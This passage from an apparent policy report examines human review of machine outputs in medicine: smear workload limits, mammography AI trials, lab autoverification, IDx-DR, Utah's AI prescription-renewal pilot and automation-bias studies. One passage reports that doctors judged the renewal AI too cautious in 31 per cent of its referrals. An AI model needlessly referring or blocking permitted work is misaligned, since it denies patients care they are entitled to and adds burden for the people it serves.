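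This gives doctors a reason to write something of their own instead of filing the printout. It gives them much less reason to have a colleague look too, because Medicare generally pays for one interpretation of each emergency ECG. It pays for a second only in unusual circumstances, such as a questionable finding, and otherwise treats it as the hospital's quality control. The fee also doesn't depend on how long the doctor looked. By 2005 there were an estimated 100 million ECGs a year in the United States, and a hurried doctor could confirm a great many of them while following all these rules.

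### Cervical smears

Hurried reading was a problem in laboratories before they had machines to help. A screener, a trained technician who is usually not a doctor, searches a slide of cervical cells for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. A pathologist, a doctor who specialises in examining cells and tissue, confirms any abnormal findings. Most negative results depend on the screener alone, so a missed abnormality can go unnoticed for years.

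In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in The Wall Street Journal that overworked screeners at high-volume laboratories were missing cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year. Under the federal rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the work must take at least eight hours. The limit follows the screener from one laboratory to another, so a second job does not bring a second allowance. It implies a minimum average time for each slide:

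8 hours × 60 = 480 minutes

480 minutes ÷ 100 slides = 4.8 minutes per slide

A screener who spends only four hours at the microscope may examine up to 50 slides. The 100-slide limit is a ceiling, and each laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for every screener based on performance. The rules on responsible charge in California and North Carolina set no such ceiling, although truss engineers reportedly review hundreds of designs a day.

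The limit of 100 came from expert opinion, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by an FDA official (Gutierrez, 2016). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners and found a median of about 4.8 minutes for a full manual examination. That supports the limit as a typical pace, but about half of the examinations took longer. To allow for the slowest quarter, a regulator might have to set the limit below 100.

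New York chose a lower limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day, or 6 minutes each. A laboratory director can raise it to 96, or 5 minutes each, for an experienced screener with a good record. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and abolishing the individual increases.

A limit on volume gives screeners time but does not show whether they used it well, so laboratories must also rescreen a share of the slides that screeners called negative, which in New York is 10 per cent. If the laboratory picks the slides at random, a missed abnormality has only a 1 in 10 chance of being among them, so rescreening does little for any one patient, but it is much better at exposing a poor screener. If someone missed 20 abnormal slides in six months, the chance that the sample would include at least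 one is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰), although the second reader would still have to spot it. The state also requires laboratories to compare each screener's results with the laboratory's overall figures and to reconsider that screener's personal limit at least every six months.

### Counting slides that a machine has searched

In 2003 and 2008, the FDA approved two machines that search a smear before the screener does. The machine picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells, called fields of view, and the screener looks at those. If they look normal and the sample is adequate, the screener reports the slide as negative without examining the rest. If the screener sees anything abnormal, or the machine fails to pick any fields, the screener examines the whole slide. A person sees part of every slide, whereas a rival system released some smears unread.

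Because the screener looks at less of each slide, the manufacturers' instructions allowed more slides a day. *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012), a consultant's submission to a federal advisory committee, gives the limits as 200 a day for one system and 170 for the other. These limits came from the manufacturers' studies, which recorded the hours worked and the slides completed but not the time spent on each slide. Laboratories also disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener had examined both in part and in full.

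In July 2010 the FDA told laboratories to convert everything into manual slides and keep the total within 100:

| What the screener examined | Counts as | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener could therefore reach 200 slides only if none of them needed a full examination. If a fraction f of the slides needs both kinds of examination, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, and the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + f). If three slides in ten need both, the maximum is 125. At that rate, 200 slides would count as 160, which at 4.8 minutes each would take nearly 13 hours.

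A pathologist explained in CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that the extra full slide applies even if the screener moves to another microscope for the second look. Under this counting method, the machine's benefit depended on how much examining it saved, and the screener had more time for the slides that turned out to be difficult.

Some specialists wanted an even lower limit. CAP Today printed a recommendation that a laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count. Gill thought almost any reduction would help but would not be enough by itself. Gutierrez instead suggested that the machine calculate personal weights for each screener from the previous two to four weeks. A fast screener could then earn a larger allowance, so the laboratory would need good accuracy checks to make the scheme safe, because missed cancers are hard to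 record, unlike speed.

### Computer-aided mammography

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again after a first reading. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection a few years later, and most clinics eventually used it.

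A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues followed 43 clinics, seven of which installed the system. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the test correctly clears, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent. That meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The clinics found cancers at essentially the same rate, 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it.

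Constance Lehman and colleagues looked again in 2015, using digital mammograms from more than 320,000 women between 2003 and 2009. They still found no gain, even though the software had been improving and radiologists had had time to get any practice they needed. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Neither study randomised the women, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit, but probably not a large one in both studies.

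The software added marks to one radiologist's screen. It did not give that radiologist more time or a second opinion, and the clinic still had to sort out the false marks.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial known as MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, tested whether AI could decide which scans needed the usual two radiologists. The AI scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

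The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the figures for the complete group were 6.4 and 5.0, and that the reading workload fell by 44 per cent without a significant rise in false alarms. That cut leaves 112 readings per 100 women instead of the 200 that double reading takes, so about one woman in eight in the AI group had a second reader.

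The single reader might find more cancers at screening and still miss others, so the main test of safety was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. It passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

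It did show higher sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers that the screening caught, and the published rates give almost exactly the trial's figures:

With AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% (73.8% in the trial's unrounded data)

Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from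 the next round of screening would help to settle the question.

MASAI also changed two things at once. Radiologists saw marks on the images, as in the American studies, and the second readers concentrated on the riskiest scans. The trial cannot separate the two effects, so it doesn't show that better marks finally made computer-aided detection work.

Gommers and colleagues concluded that programmes may consider adopting the arrangement, but programmes that require two readers, such as Germany's, would have to change their rules first. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes AI being used there alongside the two independent radiologists the rules require, with a consensus conference where necessary. The ScreenTrustCAD study also tested AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's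 result, and any scan the AI scored above a set risk level went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than ordinary double reading. Adding AI as a third reader keeps the safeguard of two radiologists, but it creates more work for a profession that is short of people. Britain chose to run its own trial first, and in February 2025 the government announced EDITH, which would involve nearly 700,000 women.

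Under MASAI's rule, the software version affects which scans get a second reader. When researchers ran two versions of the trial's AI model on past Norwegian scans, the older version, which MASAI had used, gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. The newer one gave it to 93.5 per cent. The rule would therefore have sent about 13 per cent of those cancers to a single reader with the old version and about 6 per cent with the new one. This update was an improvement, but a bad one could leave more women with cancer without a second reader, even if the written rule stayed the same. By contrast, a supplier's software update cannot change the limit of 100 smears a day.

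## When has a machine's result gone out with no person reading it?

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still looked at every scan. Other parts of medicine have released results that nobody read. Someone approves the system as a whole instead of reviewing each result, much as auditors do when they rely on a tested payment program. For blood tests, the laboratory's own director approves the system. The FDA approved a machine that sorted cervical smears and software that diagnoses an eye disease. Utah's AI policy office has agreed to a plan that could allow the same kind of approval for prescription renewals.

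### One potassium result

A hospital laboratory can produce thousands of blood results a day, most of them unremarkable. Autoverification software checks each result against fixed rules. It sends results that pass every rule to the patient's record and holds the rest for a technologist.

Potassium shows why the rules use more than the measured level. A healthy adult's blood has roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre, and a level far outside that range can stop the heart. But red blood cells contain more than twenty times as much potassium as the fluid around them, so a rough blood draw that bursts some cells can make a healthy person's result look dangerous. The analyser can detect the burst cells because they turn the fluid pink.

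Each laboratory sets its own limits. Suppose one uses those below, and three patients each had a result of 4.1 two days ago.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's control samples, whose potassium is known, read correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The analyser reports no clot, bubble or short sample | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Burst-cell index no higher than 100 | 10, pass | 240, fail | 15, pass |
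| Result between 3.0 and 6.0 | 4.3, pass | 6.4, fail | 5.4, pass |
| Change since the last result no more than 1.0 | 0.2, pass | 2.3, fail | 1.3, fail |
| Outcome | Released | Held | Held |

Patient A's doctor sees the result within seconds. For Patient B, a technologist looks at the pink sample and asks the ward for another. Patient C's result would not be worrying by itself, but a rise of 1.3 in two days could mean that the kidneys are failing or that the tube contains someone else's blood. The technologist runs the sample again and may call the ward.

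The rules cannot detect every mistake. If a nurse puts Patient A's label on the blood of another patient whose potassium is also 4.3, the result passes. But a technologist reading "4.3" on a screen would have passed it too, so the laboratory loses little by skipping the technologist's review.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, expects the laboratory director to approve the use of autoverification in writing. Staff must test the autoverification rules before using them and again after any change that could affect them. They test with invented results on either side of each limit. They also need a way to suspend automatic release quickly, for example when control samples drift, so that a technologist reviews the results.

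The share of results released automatically depends on how much work a laboratory puts into its rules. Matthew Krasowski and colleagues reported in 2014 that the University of Iowa's chemistry laboratory had raised it from 40 to 99.5 per cent over 13 years, leaving one result in 200 for a person to check. Many dangerously abnormal results now go out automatically as well, because once the rules have excluded a bad sample, holding an emergency result for a technologist only delays treatment.

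### AutoPap

Reading a Pap smear is harder to reduce to rules, because the technician is looking for a few abnormal cells among tens of thousands. AutoPap, later sold as FocalPoint, scanned each slide and scored how likely it was to be abnormal. In 1998 the FDA approved it to sort smears, so a laboratory could file up to a quarter of its slides, those with the lowest scores, as normal without anyone looking at them.

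The manufacturer, NeoPath, supported its application with a study of about 25,000 slides. Laboratories processed the slides in the usual way, with a person screening each one and a second person rescreening a random tenth of those called negative. They then processed the same slides with AutoPap and found at least as many abnormal smears.

The approval changed the quality checks as well as the first reading. Screeners examined the other three-quarters of the slides by hand, along with any the machine could not process. If a screener called a slide normal but the machine had given it a high score, the slide could go to a second screener. The machine had to select at least 15 per cent of slides for this second check, instead of a random 10 per cent.

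Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 smears. Up to 250 are filed without anyone examining them, which saves screeners' time and keeps those slides from counting toward the daily limit of 100 per screener. Second looks go to the slides most likely to have been misread, so each should find more mistakes than a random check would. This also makes the study harder to interpret, because it compared two complete arrangements and the better-targeted rescreening could have made up for abnormal slides in the unread quarter. That is a reasonable trade-off for women as a group, but a woman whose abnormal smear was in the unread quarter got no benefit from the extra checks on other people's slides.

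### IDx-DR

AutoPap only reported to a laboratory that a slide was probably normal, but IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. According to the FDA, about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so the makers designed the system for the family doctor's office.

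A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality and prompts for new ones if they are poor. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months. No eye doctor looks at the photographs, and the family doctor usually couldn't interpret them.

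Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A specialist reading centre examined more detailed images of the same eyes to establish the right answer. The 819 people with usable results divided as follows:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
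| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was therefore 173 ÷ 198, or 87.4 per cent, and specificity 556 ÷ 621, or 89.5 per cent. The published figures, adjusted for the way the trial recruited patients, were 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. Both exceeded the minimums of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the researchers and the FDA had agreed beforehand.

A patient is more likely to ask how far to trust a negative result. Of the 581 people the system cleared, 25 had the disease, about one in 23. The test is still clearly better than skipping the eye examination, and because the disease usually develops slowly, next year's test offers another chance to find it. But the test could be worse for someone who would otherwise have seen a specialist.

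IDx said it would accept liability for the system's diagnoses, and it took out malpractice insurance. Abràmoff reasoned that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph should not be held responsible for a machine's reading of it. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. For this system, the FDA's authorisation and the company's insurance take the place of the usual licensee's signature.

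### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, an experiment that began without FDA authorisation or a trial of the task itself. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office and the agency that enforces a rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, can jointly suspend that rule for a company that wants to test a product. Doctronic has one of these agreements. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

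The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions. Suppose a man has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug on the approved list. He proves his identity online and photographs the bottle. The software matches the name, reads the dose and looks him up in Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows that another doctor has since doubled his dose, the case goes to a Utah doctor. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working, what side effects he has noticed, what else he takes, and whether his health has changed. It then approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers him to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one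 of Doctronic's doctors. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The list holds about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Several Utah clinicians reviewed the list before the launch and had some riskier drugs removed.

Human review decreases in three phases. Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before anything reached a pharmacy. Doctors would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the fact, and then only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) had already reported in January that the figure of 250 applied to each class of drug. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has since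 changed the contract to count 250 prescriptions within each group.

Counting by group is an improvement, because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence about blood thinners. But if doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation used earlier for invoices). The later samples, like the rescreening of smears, would be better at catching recurring faults than rare ones. If something went wrong with 20 renewals in a month, a 5 per cent sample would include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time.

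### What the first results measured

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study was weak evidence about patients who have taken the same tablets for years.

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too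 cautious in 31 per cent of those referrals.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72. The first doctor would have agreed with about 66 of those and the second with about four more, leaving two that neither approved. Of the 28 the AI referred, about nine could have been renewed without referral.

The figure of 97 per cent overstates how well the system did. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, and approval from either was enough. If second doctors had also checked the 66 cases that the first approved, they would probably have questioned a few. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they saw only the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a laboratory result missing from it. The sample was also small, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board,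 also reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is useful to know, but two doctors can agree on a renewal that later harms the patient.

About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

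### The medical board asks Utah to stop

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider side effects, interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without that review, a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

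The state refused the next day. The two agencies' directors replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that it had written the letter outside a public meeting.

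The reply was sound about the first phase but did not answer the board's objection to the later ones, in which no doctor would see a renewal before the patient got the drug. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May addressed that objection more directly, in discussing whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' full medical records. The office argued that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. Doctors approve them in batches, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. The office conceded that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least talk to the patient face to face, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

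The office nevertheless rejected a strict requirement, partly because 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate. Instead, Doctronic must recommend that patients share their records or accept a free video appointment, and must record why if a patient declines both.

The board and the office disagree largely because the board compared the AI with what a careful doctor should do at each renewal, while the office compared it with what busy doctors actually do. Agreement rates between the AI and Doctronic's doctors cannot help settle the question, but a study could if it followed patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed and similar patients who got renewals from their usual clinics.

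The critics had a point about the drug list. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs that reviewers had allowed before launch. The office then proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and adding safeguards for others. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, and the patient would need recent laboratory results on file. The office proposed a similar requirement for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory tests. Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off the list.

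Doctors outside Utah also raised concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. On 30 July the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations asked the FSMB to push state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until somebody had reviewed their legality and safety. The groups argued that human review would become occasional, that hurried doctors would approve whatever the machine produced, and that there was little independent evidence. They wanted records of when doctors overrule the AI and wanted technology officials to defer to medical boards on medical questions.

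### Whose name is on the prescription

A licensed doctor's name appears on every AI renewal, and the office presents this as a guarantee that somebody is accountable. But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor did not deal directly with the patient. The name therefore has nearly the opposite effect of an engineer's seal, which marks who is responsible for the work.

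Patients can still sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, and IT Brief UK quotes its co-founder Adam Oskowitz as promising "we will take the risk" whether or not the AI caused the harm. But the company's terms of service stated that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would normally have been $200. In May the office called for removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. It now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance for the AI or insure themselves.

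### Where the pilot stands

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor had approved every renewal until then. Utah had not yet tried its plan for letting prescriptions go out unread. The office must approve moving any group of drugs to the second phase. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the office says it must decide whether to continue because the agreement does not renew automatically.

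In October, Utah added three more pilots to the programme, covering first prescriptions for acne, further renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these could also end up running without human review.

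Nolla Health's acne pilot has stricter conditions than Doctronic's original agreement, which named what to measure but set no pass mark. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to move past this stage only if the AI and the doctors agree at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI never misses a case it should have blocked, such as a pregnant patient. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review. The medical board now has a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla also preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI physically harms.

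### Conditions for leaving the person out

It was reasonable to release results unread from the laboratory, smear and eye systems because each did one narrow job and somebody could stop it. Each job also had a right answer to compare with, so somebody could measure how often the system was wrong.

| System | Narrow task | Known right answer | Measured error rate | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
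| Blood results | Yes | Yes, from control samples and repeat tests | Yes, with daily checks | Laboratory director |
| AutoPap | Yes | Yes, from expert rereading | Yes, in a study and through rescreening | Laboratory, FDA |
| IDx-DR | Yes | Yes, from a reading centre | Yes, in a trial | Clinic, FDA |
| Utah renewals | Fairly | Often not, since doctors disagree | Only agreement with the company's doctors | State office, company |
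| General AI drafting a design or an audit file | No | For some parts | No | Licensee, before signing |

A general AI system that drafts a whole building design has to choose the structure, estimate the loads, size the members and draw the details. Some of this work has a right answer, such as the force at each end of the Sleipner wall. Other parts, such as the choice of structure, have many acceptable answers and some dangerous ones that look acceptable. An audit file contains both kinds of work, and nobody can check a judgement about whether a customer will pay next year until then.

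The error rate is the hardest condition to meet. A laboratory measures control samples every day and knows within minutes if the analyser is wrong, but the Hartford roof stood for about five years with a fatal flaw. Designs also differ too much for a hundred good ones to show that the next will be good. An engineering firm could test an AI system on past designs with known faults, but a language model may have read the accident reports in training, so finding Hartford's missing braces would not prove that it could find a new mistake. PCAOB inspectors look at only a few dozen of a large firm's audits a year, long after the auditors have signed, which is too few and too late to measure an AI system's errors.

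An engineer or audit partner can easily stop a drafting system by refusing to sign. But a laboratory director knows from control samples when to suspend automatic release, while a licensee who has no measured error rate for the system must decide from the draft alone.

The medical systems also passed difficult cases to people. Autoverification holds odd results, AutoPap left at least three-quarters of the slides to screeners, and Doctronic's AI referred 28 per cent of requests. By contrast, a general AI system asked for a design will normally return a complete one, even for an unusual site. The person receiving it can't tell from its neatness whether the site was an easy case or one that a better system would have refused.

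Roof trusses come closer to meeting the conditions. The task is narrow, the design code gives a definite answer once the loads are known, and an engineer can retest the program after every change, as Garth Dreger did. But the tests would not reveal that a technician had put a load in the wrong place.

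## How well do signers catch a machine's errors?

When nobody can measure how often a system is wrong, the usual safeguard is item review, in which a licensee examines each output before releasing it. The safety this adds depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the licensee notices. Researchers have studied this mostly with doctors, showing them machine answers that the researchers know to be wrong to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement would have been better.

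### Wrong readings of ECGs and mammograms

In an early experiment, published in 2003, Theodore Tsai and colleagues had hospital residents read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's printed interpretation. Overall, the printout raised the share of findings that residents read correctly from 49 to 55 per cent. When the printout was wrong, though, residents made the same mistake 68 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent when they could not see it.

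*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG software reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected about 60 per cent of these errors but missed the other 36, and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately. The study did not count patients whose disorder the software had missed.

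In the best-known experiment with mammograms, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
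|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong score more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from the wrong ones, because the radiologists never scored mammograms without a suggestion, and the correct suggestions presumably helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the AI was simulated. It was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, an error rate a clinic would be unlikely to tolerate.

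In a study published in July 2026 and reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking cameras recorded about 6 per cent fewer fixations per second on those images. That change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may have seen nearly as much as before and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance.

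False marks did less harm. When the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases with its help and 21 per cent without it. In one normal mammogram, the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10 and 35 per cent, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged the image fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but they have to find a problem the AI has missed on their own. The engineers at Hartford were in that position when their model left out the braces.

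### Doctors advised by language models

In mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

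The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those with sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points on average. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

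*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology on 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

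In 48 of these decisions the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of them. It mattered a great deal whether they thought the sources supported the model:

- If at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases.
- If none did, they gave it up in 2 of 25.

Citations also helped doctors accept good advice. When the doctor was wrong and the model right, the doctor switched 77 per cent of the time if a source seemed to support the model and 34 per cent if not. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the misleading ones may have come with harder questions. Even so, a reference to the building code or an accounting standard does not prove that an AI draft is right, and the signer has to read it and decide whether it applies.

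Doctors also reject good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

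Some of the same researchers then designed a system that compared the doctor's reasoning with its own, and tested it on 70 American doctors (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The average score was 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent for doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85 per cent for doctors who saw it first. The AI alone did at least as well as either group. After seeing the AI's opinion, the doctors who had answered first improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

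These trials used written cases, but two studies in Kenya followed real patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics there, uses a language model to check its clinicians' notes and give advice with a green, yellow or red light. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes, so the clinicians kept out about 42 per cent. However, in 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version.

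*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same system in 2025, covering 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of their patients and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel thought their decision to follow or depart from it was unjustified in 716 cases. In this clinic chain, clinicians' failure to act on good warnings was a bigger problem than following the AI uncritically.

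### Auditors and engineers

Accountants also make both kinds of mistake. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills discounted good advice from specialists who had used it. CFO Dive reports on a study by Choi and Xie, who warned that less experienced accountants may rely on AI even when its stated confidence is low. The benefits of AI can still outweigh these errors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best.

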